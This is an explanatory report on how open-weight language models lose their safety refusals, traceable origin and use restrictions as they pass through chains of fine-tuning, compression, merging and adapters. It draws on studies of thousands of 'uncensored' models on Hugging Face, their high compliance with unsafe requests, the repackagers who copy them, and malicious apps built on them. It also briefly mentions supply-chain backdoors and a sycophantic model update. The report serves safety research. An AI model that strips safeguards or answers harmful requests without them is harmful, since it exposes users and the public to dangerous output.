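# Laundering unsafe behavior through fine-tuning chains of open-weight models

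## Open-weight models, their derivatives and what laundering means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. People who download such a model often alter it, for instance by training it further on legal documents or shrinking it to run on a laptop, and then publish the result for others to alter again. Along the way, a model can lose its developer's safeguards and the record of where it came from, and end up with no one responsible for what it does. Laundering means passing behavior through intermediate models so that safeguards, the record of origin or responsibility for the behavior disappear.

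Most developers who publish a model's weights keep the training code and data private, so open-weight does not mean open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review, makes this point and stresses that nobody can undo a release, because copies remain on other people's machines even after a website takes the file down. Open weights also have benefits, since outside researchers can study the model, users can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and small teams can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary models.

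Much of the publishing happens on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website for publishing and downloading models). *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing model ancestry, reports that the hub held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026.

### Why refusals are easier to lose than knowledge

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what text the model produces for a given input. Developers set these numbers by training. In the long first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge in this stage. Post-training then uses far less data to make the model follow instructions, and one part of it, safety post-training, teaches the model to decline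 harmful requests. Both stages adjust the same weights, so there is no separate safety component that a developer could lock.

Some developers also ship filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These filters are separate from the weights, so anyone running the model can trivially switch them off, as the UK AI Security Institute notes. They still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

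Safety post-training mostly changes what a model is willing to express. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models at different stages of training on cultural questions, including sensitive ones. Models refused more of the sensitive questions after safety training, but the average score of the answers they still gave rose from about 0.48 before post-training to about 0.66 in the final versions. *The Alignment Veto* calls this "gating rather than erasure". The evidence is only suggestive, because the score covers only the questions that a model agreed to answer, which may have been the easier ones.

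A more general argument comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that post-training only brings it to the surface. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by defining the complexity of a task T given a model with weights θ. This complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ on the task using the model. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so the researchers built short programs and treated their size as an upper bound. They tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks a 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong performance from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Models that had only been pretrained could reach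 the same scores, but they typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training reduced the required size by several orders of magnitude.

Critics of the hypothesis reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of further training, which should not happen if the ability were already there. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also did not measure refusals, so their result makes it plausible that a small change can redirect a large model but is not direct evidence about safeguards. Casper and colleagues provide some direct evidence in their review, which reports that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards and that a defense can at most make this laborious. Knowledge, unlike safeguards, is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, so some developers now try to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data instead.

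### Five ways to make a derivative

A derivative is a model that someone makes from another model, its parent. There are five common ways to do it.

| Derivative | What the maker does | What passes from the parent | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Trains the parent further on new examples | Most knowledge and habits, in adjusted parameters | The parent's name, if the maker enters it |
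| Adapter | Trains a small file of extra parameters and leaves the parent's own alone | Everything, since the user loads parent and adapter together | The parent's name, which users need in order to run the adapter |
| Merge | Combines the parameters of two or more models | A blend, with no guarantee about whose safeguards survive | A list of parents, if the maker enters it |
| Compressed copy | Stores the parameters at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on ordinary computers | Nearly all behavior, wanted or unwanted | The parent's name, if the maker enters it |
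| Distilled student | Trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model | Only what the teacher's outputs convey | At best a sentence in the description |

Fine-tuning, adapters, merging and compression all reuse the parent's parameters. Distillation trains a student model on the teacher's answers and doesn't need the teacher's weights, so the teacher doesn't have to be an open-weight model.

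This difference affects how a model's ancestry is recorded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, told its annotators to count a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights. Under that rule, a distilled student counts only if its maker started from an existing model, and the family tree then shows the starting model but not the teacher. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, a publisher can name one or more parents in a model's description, and the site recognizes four relations: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized (compressed). It has no relation for a teacher, though some publishers mention one in the text.

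A model's declared lineage is the ancestry its publisher states in this field. The field is optional, the hub does not verify it, and *modelDNA* calls it "frequently absent". Inferred lineage is an estimate of the model's ancestry from its parameters or outputs.

### Three losses under one word

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) compared benchmark cheating to money laundering in *Data Laundering*, published in December 2024, and borrowed the crime's three phases. In "placement" they trained a teacher model directly on the answers to a test. In "layering" they distilled that teacher into a student using an unrelated, legitimate set of questions, so the student never saw the test. In "integration" they gave the student the test. On GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, a tiny model scored about 74% with the tainted teacher and about 26%, which is chance level, without it. OpenAI's o1 scored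 77%. They warn that a researcher could do the same thing by accident by distilling from a teacher whose training data is unknown.

Applied to unsafe behavior, the word covers three different losses, and they need separate evidence.

A model loses its safeguards when its trained refusals weaken. Testers measure this with a compliance rate, the share of unsafe test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. If someone weakens the refusals deliberately, the result is a safety-removed model, which its maker usually advertises as "uncensored". The laundering metaphor fits these models badly because the label doesn't hide the removal.

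A derivative's origin is lost when a reader can no longer tell which model it came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have descriptions whose wording indicates automatic generation. Because the trees rely on declared parents, the study cannot count the worst cases of lost origin, which are models that name no parent.

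The remaining loss is that of a responsible party, someone who set terms for the model's use or who would answer for a breach. Changes in licenses partly show this loss. Across 320,065 parent-child pairs, Laufer and colleagues found that the license changed in 15%, mostly toward looser terms. The license on Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses, such as producing sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. But when a derivative's license differs from Gemma's, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts what people may use a model for.

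Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, followed the same problem over longer distances. They traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with visible use restrictions, up to ten derivations away. The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, which leaves roughly a fifth after three. At seven steps, public evidence was enough to determine which terms applied for only 9% of models. Restrictions disappear from view because a model's abilities are passed on in its parameters, but its terms have to be restated by each new publisher. Software packages on PyPI, the main Python repository, showed no comparable collapse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the packages' machine-readable declarations. These findings concern only visible terms. A restriction that nobody restates may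 still be legally binding, but the people it binds have no easy way to find out.

### An invented chain

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model with safety post-training, a long description and a license that forbids certain uses. The only thing lost so far is the company's ability to see who uses the model and how.

A hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, weakens its refusals and uploads the result under a pseudonym. The description calls it "uncensored" and names the parent model. The safeguards are now gone, but the model's origin is still clear. Responsibility is already harder to assign, because a pseudonymous account has replaced a company with a legal department. At this point almost anyone could notice the change, including the hub's staff, the original developer and any visitor who reads the page.

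A repackager then converts popular models into compressed copies by the hundred. The repackager gives the copy of the hobbyist's model a new, neutral name, leaves the parent field blank and omits the word "uncensored" from the two-line description, so the model's origin is now lost as well. A casual visitor sees an ordinary small model. The hobbyist might recognize it, and a specialist with both files could compare their parameters, but the specialist would need a reason to suspect this copy among millions of others.

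Finally, an app maker wants a cheap model for a homework helper. The compressed copy runs well on modest hardware, so the app maker adds an adapter for a friendly tone and launches. Students see only the app's name. The company that wrote the license does not know about the app, the hobbyist warned everyone who read the original page, and the repackager only changed a file format. Nobody who knows that the refusals are gone deals with the students. The app maker could still have caught the problem by testing the model with some unsafe requests before launch, even without knowing where the model came from. After launch, a student may get an answer that the original model would have refused to give, and can't trace it past the app.

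### Who would do this, and what a chain adds

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts the relevant actors into four tiers. Ordinary users change nothing and rely on what others publish. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain and re-engineer a whole model, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power on the scale of the original developer's. The tiers matter most in combination, because once one capable team has stripped the safeguards and re-released the model, ordinary users only have to download it.

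Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest models to stay concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running such a model takes powerful hardware. Compression and distillation lower that hardware requirement for everyone further down the chain.

One altered model is enough for a person who wants harmful answers for private use, but a chain helps someone who wants to distribute the model. A neutral-looking descendant can reach people and products that would avoid a model with "uncensored" in its name. It can also stay online after the hub deletes the hobbyist's upload, because a search for descendants will not turn up a copy that declares no parent. Each publisher in the chain can also blame another. Casper and colleagues warn that supply chains with many stages make it easier for a single actor to insert harmful behavior, including backdoors, which are hidden responses to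 a secret trigger. Fine-tuned models can also inherit flaws that no one planted. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attack prompts developed against a parent work better on its fine-tuned children than prompts developed against unrelated models.

This argument is about incentives and opportunities, so it can't be used to estimate how often anyone builds such a chain on purpose. All three losses can happen without bad intent. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's refusals, so a developer who only wanted better legal summaries can end up with a less safe model. Terms of use are lost when a publisher neglects to copy them.

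Well-funded companies can also fail to disclose a model's origin. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without saying that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Cursor had done substantial training of its own on the model. VentureBeat observed that any company building on open models faces a similar choice, because so many of the strongest ones are Chinese. According to Dataconomy, Moonshot said the use was part of an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Nothing suggests that safeguards were at issue, but Cursor's customers did not know which model Composer 2 was built on until the company confirmed it.

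## Safety-removed models on Hugging Face: how they behave and how copies spread

Many people who weaken a model's refusals say so on the model's page, so some of these models can be counted. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models under one popular label for safety removal in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 across three such labels in July.

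Uploaders write the labels themselves, so a label doesn't prove that a model answers unsafe requests. Several pages with the same label may also hold copies of one model. Researchers had to run some of these models to learn how they behave, and trace the rest to learn where the copies come from.

### How altered models respond to unsafe requests

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" in model names, tags and descriptions. By September 9, 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files, usually one model each) from 1,303 accounts. That was about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models then on Hugging Face.

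Running all of them would have taken too much computing power, so Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and, for comparison, five that still had their original safety post-training. A script chose the altered models from each major family, favoring large, recent ones that people can run on their own machines. Sokhansanj gave each model 50 unsafe requests on subjects including fraud, self-harm, disinformation and discrimination, and avoided well-known safety tests because the makers of altered models might have used them in training. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the answers. Partial and full answers both counted toward the compliance rate, and garbled ones counted as refusals.

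On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified models with 80.0%. For outright requests for harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests that invited prejudice against a group, perhaps because the people who remove safeguards don't prioritize those requests.

One of the five unmodified models raised the baseline. It complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. DeepSeek had made it by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its much larger R1, and nobody had set out to make it less safe. Five models is a small comparison group, but even against a baseline of 39%, the modified models' compliance rate would be about 40 percentage points higher.

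The 80% shows how rarely altered models refuse, not what share of their answers are dangerous. Some of the requests test rules specific to the EU or China, including Chinese limits on political speech, and few readers elsewhere would call a model unsafe for answering those. Sokhansanj measured whether the models answered but did not check whether their instructions would work.

Model size had no consistent effect on compliance. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion, and the second most compliant model was a compressed copy. Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can therefore use one that runs on a gaming computer, though its answers may be worse than a large model's. Sokhansanj argues that removing safeguards reduces ability only slightly, because only about 3% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense. That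 is weak evidence, since a model can write fluent text and still have become worse at chemistry or programming, and the study didn't test the models on ordinary tasks.

Sokhansanj labeled 300 answers by hand and compared five AI graders against those labels. GPT-5 agreed on whether a model had complied in 99.7% of cases, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B agreed in 68.3%. Sokhansanj also wrote the requests and defined the categories, so the agreement shows that GPT-5 applied one researcher's standard faithfully, and other people might have judged some answers differently.

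*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a separate test, which gave 55 harmful requests to 84 models without safeguards and 22 with them. The models without safeguards answered 69.3% of the requests and the others 23.1%. The method was cruder because it counted any response containing none of 227 stock refusal phrases as an answer, even if the response was vague or evasive. To compensate, two AI graders also scored each response for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scores averaged 4.2 for the models without safeguards and 1.9 for the others.

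Lin and colleagues also compared compressed copies of altered models with the models they came from. The copies answered 68.1% of the harmful requests and their parents answered 71.9%, with nearly identical harm scores. The sample included about a dozen compressed copies, so the four-point difference means little, and the result fits the general rule that compression preserves a model's behavior. Compressed copies make up about three quarters of all the models that Lin and colleagues identified, so most of the models in circulation behave roughly like their altered parents.

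### Finding models through their relatives

A keyword search can't find a model whose page doesn't contain the keywords. Lin and colleagues tried to find such models through their links to other models and datasets. Someone may give a model a neutral name and say nothing about safeguards but still mention the model they started from or the data they used, as most publishers do for practical reasons.

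The researchers drew a graph of 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets from Hugging Face. An arrow runs from one item to another if the second derives from the first, for instance by fine-tuning, merging, compression or plain duplication. They then labeled a small part of the graph by hand and trained a neural network to label the rest. For each model v, the network computes

h′_v = Σ α_vu · W · h_u

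where the sum runs over the model's neighbors u in the graph. The term h_u is a list of numbers that summarizes what a neighbor's page says about it, W is a set of weights that the network learns, and α_vu, also learned, sets how much that neighbor should count. A final step turns h′_v into a probability that the model lacks safeguards. In effect, the network judges a model partly by its own description and partly by the company it keeps.

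The network can catch unsafe models that keywords miss. One model's page didn't mention whether it had safeguards, but it listed training data known to contain harmful answers, and its parent model had no safeguards. The network classed the model as unsafe because of those links. When the researchers tested it, the model answered 93% of the harmful requests.

The network labeled 11,598 models as lacking safeguards. It was right on 99% of the models whose status the researchers already knew, compared with 74% for keyword matching and 85% for a language model that read the pages.

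However, the 99% comes from fairly easy cases. The known unsafe models were ones whose makers had tagged them as uncensored or that a public directory listed as such, and the known safe ones came from established organizations whose pages describe safety training. Hardly any were disguised models, which the method is meant to find. Of the 17,104 models in the pool, 15,732 came from searches for words like "uncensored", so the network mostly sorted models that keywords had already found. The graph also has no links for a model whose publisher names neither its parent nor its data, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that publishers can conceal or falsify the information the graph depends on.

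The total of 11,598 also includes models that nobody altered. The most downloaded, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model that the French company Mistral AI released without any moderation, so it had no refusals to remove. The earliest models in the count, from March 2022, include GPT-J and GPT-Neo. The total is best read as a count of models without working safeguards, only some of which had their safeguards removed.

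### Producers and repackagers

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a September 2026 study by the AI security company 10a Labs, separates the people who remove safeguards from the people who copy the results, which neither of the other two studies does. Its researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 accounts already known for publishing such models. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. They used GPT-5 to sort the repositories, and it rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original safety-removed models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

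At least 1,055 accounts produced originals and at least 1,011 published copies, but only 24% of the producers did both. Most producers (61%) published a single model, and 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. Copying is much more concentrated, and three accounts published 52% of the copies.

Repackagers exist because the original models are often hard to run. A model of the most common size in Sokhansanj's collection, about 8 billion parameters, takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. At a quarter of that precision, it needs about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can handle. The largest repackager describes itself as a team and runs a partly automated service that takes public requests, with around 3,000 discussions so far. Another of the top three has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, but only 364 of them were in the safety-removed count. 10a Labs saw no sign that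 producers coordinate with repackagers, who can simply take whatever is public and popular.

That makes it hard to infer an account's motives from the models it copies. One large account chose models by searching for words related to safety removal, but an account that converts nearly every model will also copy altered ones. Either way, the copies become available to the public.

The supply of originals grew sharply at the end of 2025. Sokhansanj had noticed a slowdown earlier that year and linked it to a shortage of notable new base models. In November, a tool appeared that automated the removal of safeguards, which had required some knowledge of how models work internally. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640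 to more than 1,055.

The tool probably doesn't account for the whole increase. In early 2026 it produced 54% of new originals. If that share held for the whole period, other methods still produced about 155 models a month, well above the old total of 89. New base models, or more people interested in the subject, could explain part of that. It is also unclear how 21% of all the originals were altered, because their makers didn't describe the method on the model pages, and the tool may have produced some of these too.

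The parent models have also changed. Derivatives of Chinese developers' models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen, made up 1% of new repositories at the start of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability. Qwen is widely used and comes in convenient sizes, and the big repackagers copy derivatives of both Chinese and Western models.

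### What would survive if the largest accounts vanished

Each original has an average of 8,164 / 3,471 ≈ 2.35 compressed copies. 10a Labs concludes that deleting an original barely affects whether people can get the model, since the copies sit in other accounts. The system looks most fragile in its reliance on a few repackagers. The three largest hold 2,905, 936 and 364 copies, or 4,205 in total. If they and all their uploads disappeared and nobody replaced them, 8,164 − 4,205 = 3,959 copies would remain.

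| What disappears | Compressed copies left | Copies per original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8,164 | 2.35 |
| Only the account with 936 copies | 7,228 | 2.08 |
| The three largest repackagers | 3,959 | 1.14 |
| The five largest repackagers | 3,614 | 1.04 |
| Every original, but no repackager | 8,164 | No originals left |

Removing the three accounts with the most copies would cut the number of copies by about half. The remaining copies would still slightly outnumber the originals, which would also stay up. Removing two more accounts would have little further effect, because the rest of the copies are spread thinly over about a thousand accounts.

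The number of copies per original varies widely around these averages. One producer's 192 originals gave rise to about 1,800 copies by other people, an average of more than nine each. The average for everyone else is about 1.9. Popular models would probably survive the loss of any few accounts, but an obscure one may have only one copy or none. How many originals would lose their last copy depends on whether the big repackagers copy the same models as everyone else, which the published totals don't show.

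The assumption that nobody steps in to replace the lost copies also makes the spread look easier to limit than it is. Compression is routine and largely automated. In early 2026, accounts of all kinds were uploading between 879 and 1,077 safety-removed models and copies a month, so the 4,205 lost copies equal four or five months of uploads at that rate. A successor could also skip the old copies that nobody wants.

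Part of this scenario has already happened. The second-largest repackager, the account with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models some time after 10a Labs finished collecting data. 10a Labs does not say who removed the account or why; it could have been Hugging Face or the owner. If nobody replaced the copies, the average fell from 2.35 to 2.08 copies per original, as the table shows.

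10a Labs writes that this account's copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". That is plausible, since anyone could have downloaded and re-uploaded them, but the company gives no count from after the removal, so it's unclear how much difference the removal made. Searching again for each of the 936 models on the list would give better evidence of persistence than the averages do.

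Lin and colleagues searched five smaller hubs for their 11,598 models and found 3,826 of them (33%). Most were on two Chinese platforms, OpenCSG and ModelScope, and their pages named Hugging Face as the source. Deleting a model from one hub doesn't remove its copies on others. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in April 2025. When testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. The company could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

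Taking down large accounts might still reduce how many people use these models, because downloads are even more concentrated than copying. In Sokhansanj's data, the five most popular accounts had 60.6% of all tracked downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the 60% as the share of the "top 5%" of providers, which must be a mistake, since 5% of 1,303 accounts would be 65, and the top 20 alone exceed that share.) The largest repackager had 21.5%. If it disappeared, its users would have to find a substitute, and some might not look for one.

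Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing models without safeguards free to everyone is a different matter. A takedown, if it helped at all, would mainly hinder people who lack the skill or patience to remove the safeguards themselves.

It is less clear whether most downloads are of compressed copies. Repositories marked as compressed make up 47.5% of Sokhansanj's collection but only 10.1% of its downloads, which suggests that users prefer the full versions. If so, repackaging matters less than 10a Labs suggests. But the labels are unreliable, because Sokhansanj counted any repository without a compression tag as full precision. The largest account in both studies repackages models in compressed form, and its 21.5% share of downloads is hard to reconcile with 10.1%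 for all compressed models. The true figure is probably higher, though nobody has checked the files.

### From Mistral to Venice.ai

The best-documented chain in these studies starts with Mistral-Small-24B, an ordinary commercial model with open weights and 24 billion parameters, published by Mistral AI. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, paid the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of uncensored models, to make a version with its refusals removed. Venice.ai reports that the resulting model, Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, refuses 2.2% of requests.

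That number comes from the company's own test, and as a seller the company wants it to be low. There is no figure for the parent model on the same requests. The closest comparison is from Sokhansanj's study, where an unmodified version of Mistral-Small-24B was among the four models that complied with 18% of unsafe requests or less. The two tests used different questions, so they show the direction of the change but not its exact size.

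10a Labs found 73 redistributions of the Venice edition on Hugging Face, about thirty times the average for an original. They came from the same repackagers, including the largest ones, who copy hobbyists' models. So a company paid for the alteration, and other people then spread it. The company didn't pay them and, as far as anyone has shown, had no contact with them.

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 77 repositories use either the Dolphin model or Venice.ai's online service. They include chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Fewer than 77 of these applications, and perhaps far fewer, run on the altered Mistral model, because those that connect to Venice.ai may use any of its 144 models, including mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

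In this chain the safeguards disappear in one step, when Dolphin's creator alters the model. The model's origin remains traceable as long as people keep the name. Responsibility is divided between Mistral AI, which published a model with refusals; Dolphin's creator, who removed them on commission; Venice.ai, which paid for the work and advertises the result; and dozens of repackagers and programmers who didn't change the model's behavior. Venice.ai is easier to identify than a pseudonymous hobbyist, but someone who downloads one of the 73 copies doesn't deal with Venice.ai at all.

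In another Dolphin chain, the origin did disappear at the last step. Lin and colleagues studied Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 a month. They worked out from users' discussions on the company's chat server that two of its models were Dolphin derivatives, one of a Mistral model and the other of Meta's Llama 3. In both cases the service used a compressed copy from a separate account. Customers saw only the labels "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin and colleagues think the company chose these names to conceal where the models came from, but a simpler explanation is that subscribers don't care about model names. Either way, customers could not have traced the models from the labels, and the researchers could do so only because other users had discussed them.

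### Who builds on these models

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software built on safety-removed models and found 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools 16%, and document-processing software another 16%. The company classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the lack of safeguards.

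10a Labs classified all of the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It counted none as harmless, not even a program that summarizes documents on a user's own computer. It reasons that using a model without safeguards is a deliberate choice, but a programmer may have picked the model because it was free and easy to install. The inclusion criteria were also broad enough to cover a repository that merely recommended such a model in its instructions.

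Lin and colleagues found a much lower share in a smaller set. Two security specialists reviewed 229 GitHub applications built on models without safeguards and judged 14 of them, about 6%, to be designed for malicious purposes. They described most of the rest as locally run services with benign aims. The specialists classified all 14 as "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, including one program that imitates Hitler, so they and 10a Labs seem to have been looking for somewhat different things. The share of malicious applications depends heavily on the definition, and 25% is not a settled estimate.

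Most of these projects have also attracted little attention. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each. A public repository shows that someone wrote the code but gives little evidence of whether anyone runs it, and a serious criminal would be unlikely to publish at all.

Dolphin models power 30% of the applications, far more than their share of models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs attributes this to convenience. Ollama, a program that runs models on a personal computer, includes Dolphin in its catalog, so a programmer can install it with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, several months before the automated removal tool appeared, which fits the view that ease of use matters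 more than the number of models available. The timing is only suggestive, because interest in running AI at home was also growing for other reasons.

Some developers build harmful applications on existing models without altering the models further. 10a Labs describes one who made a hacking assistant and a malware generator from an older Dolphin model by adding instructions, connections to other software and a user interface. Testing the model alone would show that it answers unsafe requests, but not what the application does with it.

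Some commercial websites also violate model licenses at this stage. Lin and colleagues found 98 open models without safeguards behind commercial websites, and 25 of those models had licenses that forbid commercial use. Anyone could have looked up these terms, so a record of a model's ancestry would not have prevented the violations by itself.

It is harder to find out what people do with the models on their own computers, because the software works offline and no company sees the questions. Michigan Public collected some anecdotes. X users said they used altered models to make pornography, and a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended a removal tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. The same report also describes legitimate uses. Security researchers use models without refusals to study attacks,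 and law enforcement may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The developer of one popular removal tool defends it on the grounds that a handful of companies otherwise decide which questions people may ask.

Download counts don't show how common any of this is. Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository but doesn't publish how many people they represent. Someone who rents a cloud computer may download the same model every time the machine starts, which inflates the count, while a service like Muah.AI needs only one download to reach thousands of people. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million tracked downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. About a tenth of the 8,608 repositories had no download data.

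### What the counts leave out

The totals in these studies and news reports differ partly because they count different things.

| Source | Count | Data up to | How the models came to light | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Relationships, within a pool that came mostly from keywords | Models without safeguards, some of which never had any |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | September 2025 | Keywords | Originals and copies |
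| 10a Labs | 12,360 | March 2026 | Keywords and 15 known producers | Originals, copies, merges and 178 datasets |
| Michigan Public | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | One label | Any model with the label |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Three labels | Any model with one of the labels |

The counts for mid-2026 are lower because the searches were narrower, so the counts don't show a trend over time. There is no evidence that the number of models fell by half in the spring.

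The keyword counts may wrongly include some models. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also describes interactive fiction models whose safeguards nobody removed. 10a Labs filtered its results, but only with a single pass by one AI classifier. It had no people check the results and did not measure how often the classifier was wrong.

Errors of that kind could change the persistence calculation, which uses the average number of copies per original. If a tenth of the supposed originals were really copies, the average would be about 2.7 instead of 2.35. If a tenth of the supposed copies were really originals, it would be 1.7. Neither error would change the general pattern of many copies in few accounts, because that depends on who uploaded each model.

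The bigger gap concerns safety-removed models whose pages don't disclose the removal. 10a Labs identified the base model for all but 6.3% of its entries, but that figure probably understates how often a safety-removed model's origin is lost. The company found these entries mainly because their pages use words associated with safety removal, and a publisher who is open about the removal is likely to be open about the parent model too. The 6.3% consists mostly of compressed copies with custom names and no information about the parent. These are close to what a laundered model would look like, except that something on their pages still revealed the safety removal. A copy with a neutral name and an empty description would not have entered the data.

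None of this shows that hidden derivatives are common. Makers have little reason to hide that a model's safety training has been removed when thousands of other models on the hub openly advertise it, and those who want downloads have a reason to advertise it too. Some people do have a motive to hide it, such as avoiding a takedown, but the keyword studies can't measure how many.

Testing a random sample of models could help estimate how many hidden safety-removed models are on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model takes at least ten minutes, so one machine would have needed more than 13 years to try all 700,000 language models that were on the hub in mid-2024. A random sample of 3,000 would take about three weeks. If none were hidden safety-removed models, the true share would very likely be below 0.1%. That could still mean up to 700 hidden models among the 700,000,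 and the hub has grown a great deal since. Testers would also need to know a model's parent to tell whether it had lost its refusals or never had any.

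## Adapters and merged models: what happens to safeguards when parts are combined

Adapters and merged models are harder to predict than compressed copies. A compressed copy keeps nearly all of its parent's behavior, so a test of the parent is a good guide to the copy. But an adapter does nothing until someone loads it onto a model, and a merge combines parameters from models that may have had very different safety training.

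### How an adapter changes a model

A language model keeps most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that is now the standard way to make an adapter. It leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

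W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Their product, BA, is the same size as W, so the adapter can still change every number in W. The rank limits how varied the changes can be, because every row of BA is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A.

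For GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Files that small are easy to share, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people download and use them without any institutional review. Users can also add BA to W once and save the result as an ordinary full-sized model that runs at normal speed. This model no longer needs the parent to run, so its publisher has one less reason to name the parent.

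Adapters are small enough to scan quickly, but a person can learn little by looking at the file. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) examined public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that a 13-megabyte mathematics adapter changed the model substantially, while a 160-megabyte "code" adapter did almost nothing. The researchers multiplied each adapter's B and A matrices and measured the overall size of the resulting change, which was 16.6 for the mathematics adapter and 0.02 for the "code" adapter.

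Another adapter's page advertised it for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named the older Llama 3 as its parent. When the researchers added it to a merge of four other adapters, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. A quick comparison on ten short prompts had shown no problem. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), a paper on screening uploads, argues more generally that an adapter has no capability on its own, because its effect depends on how people use it.

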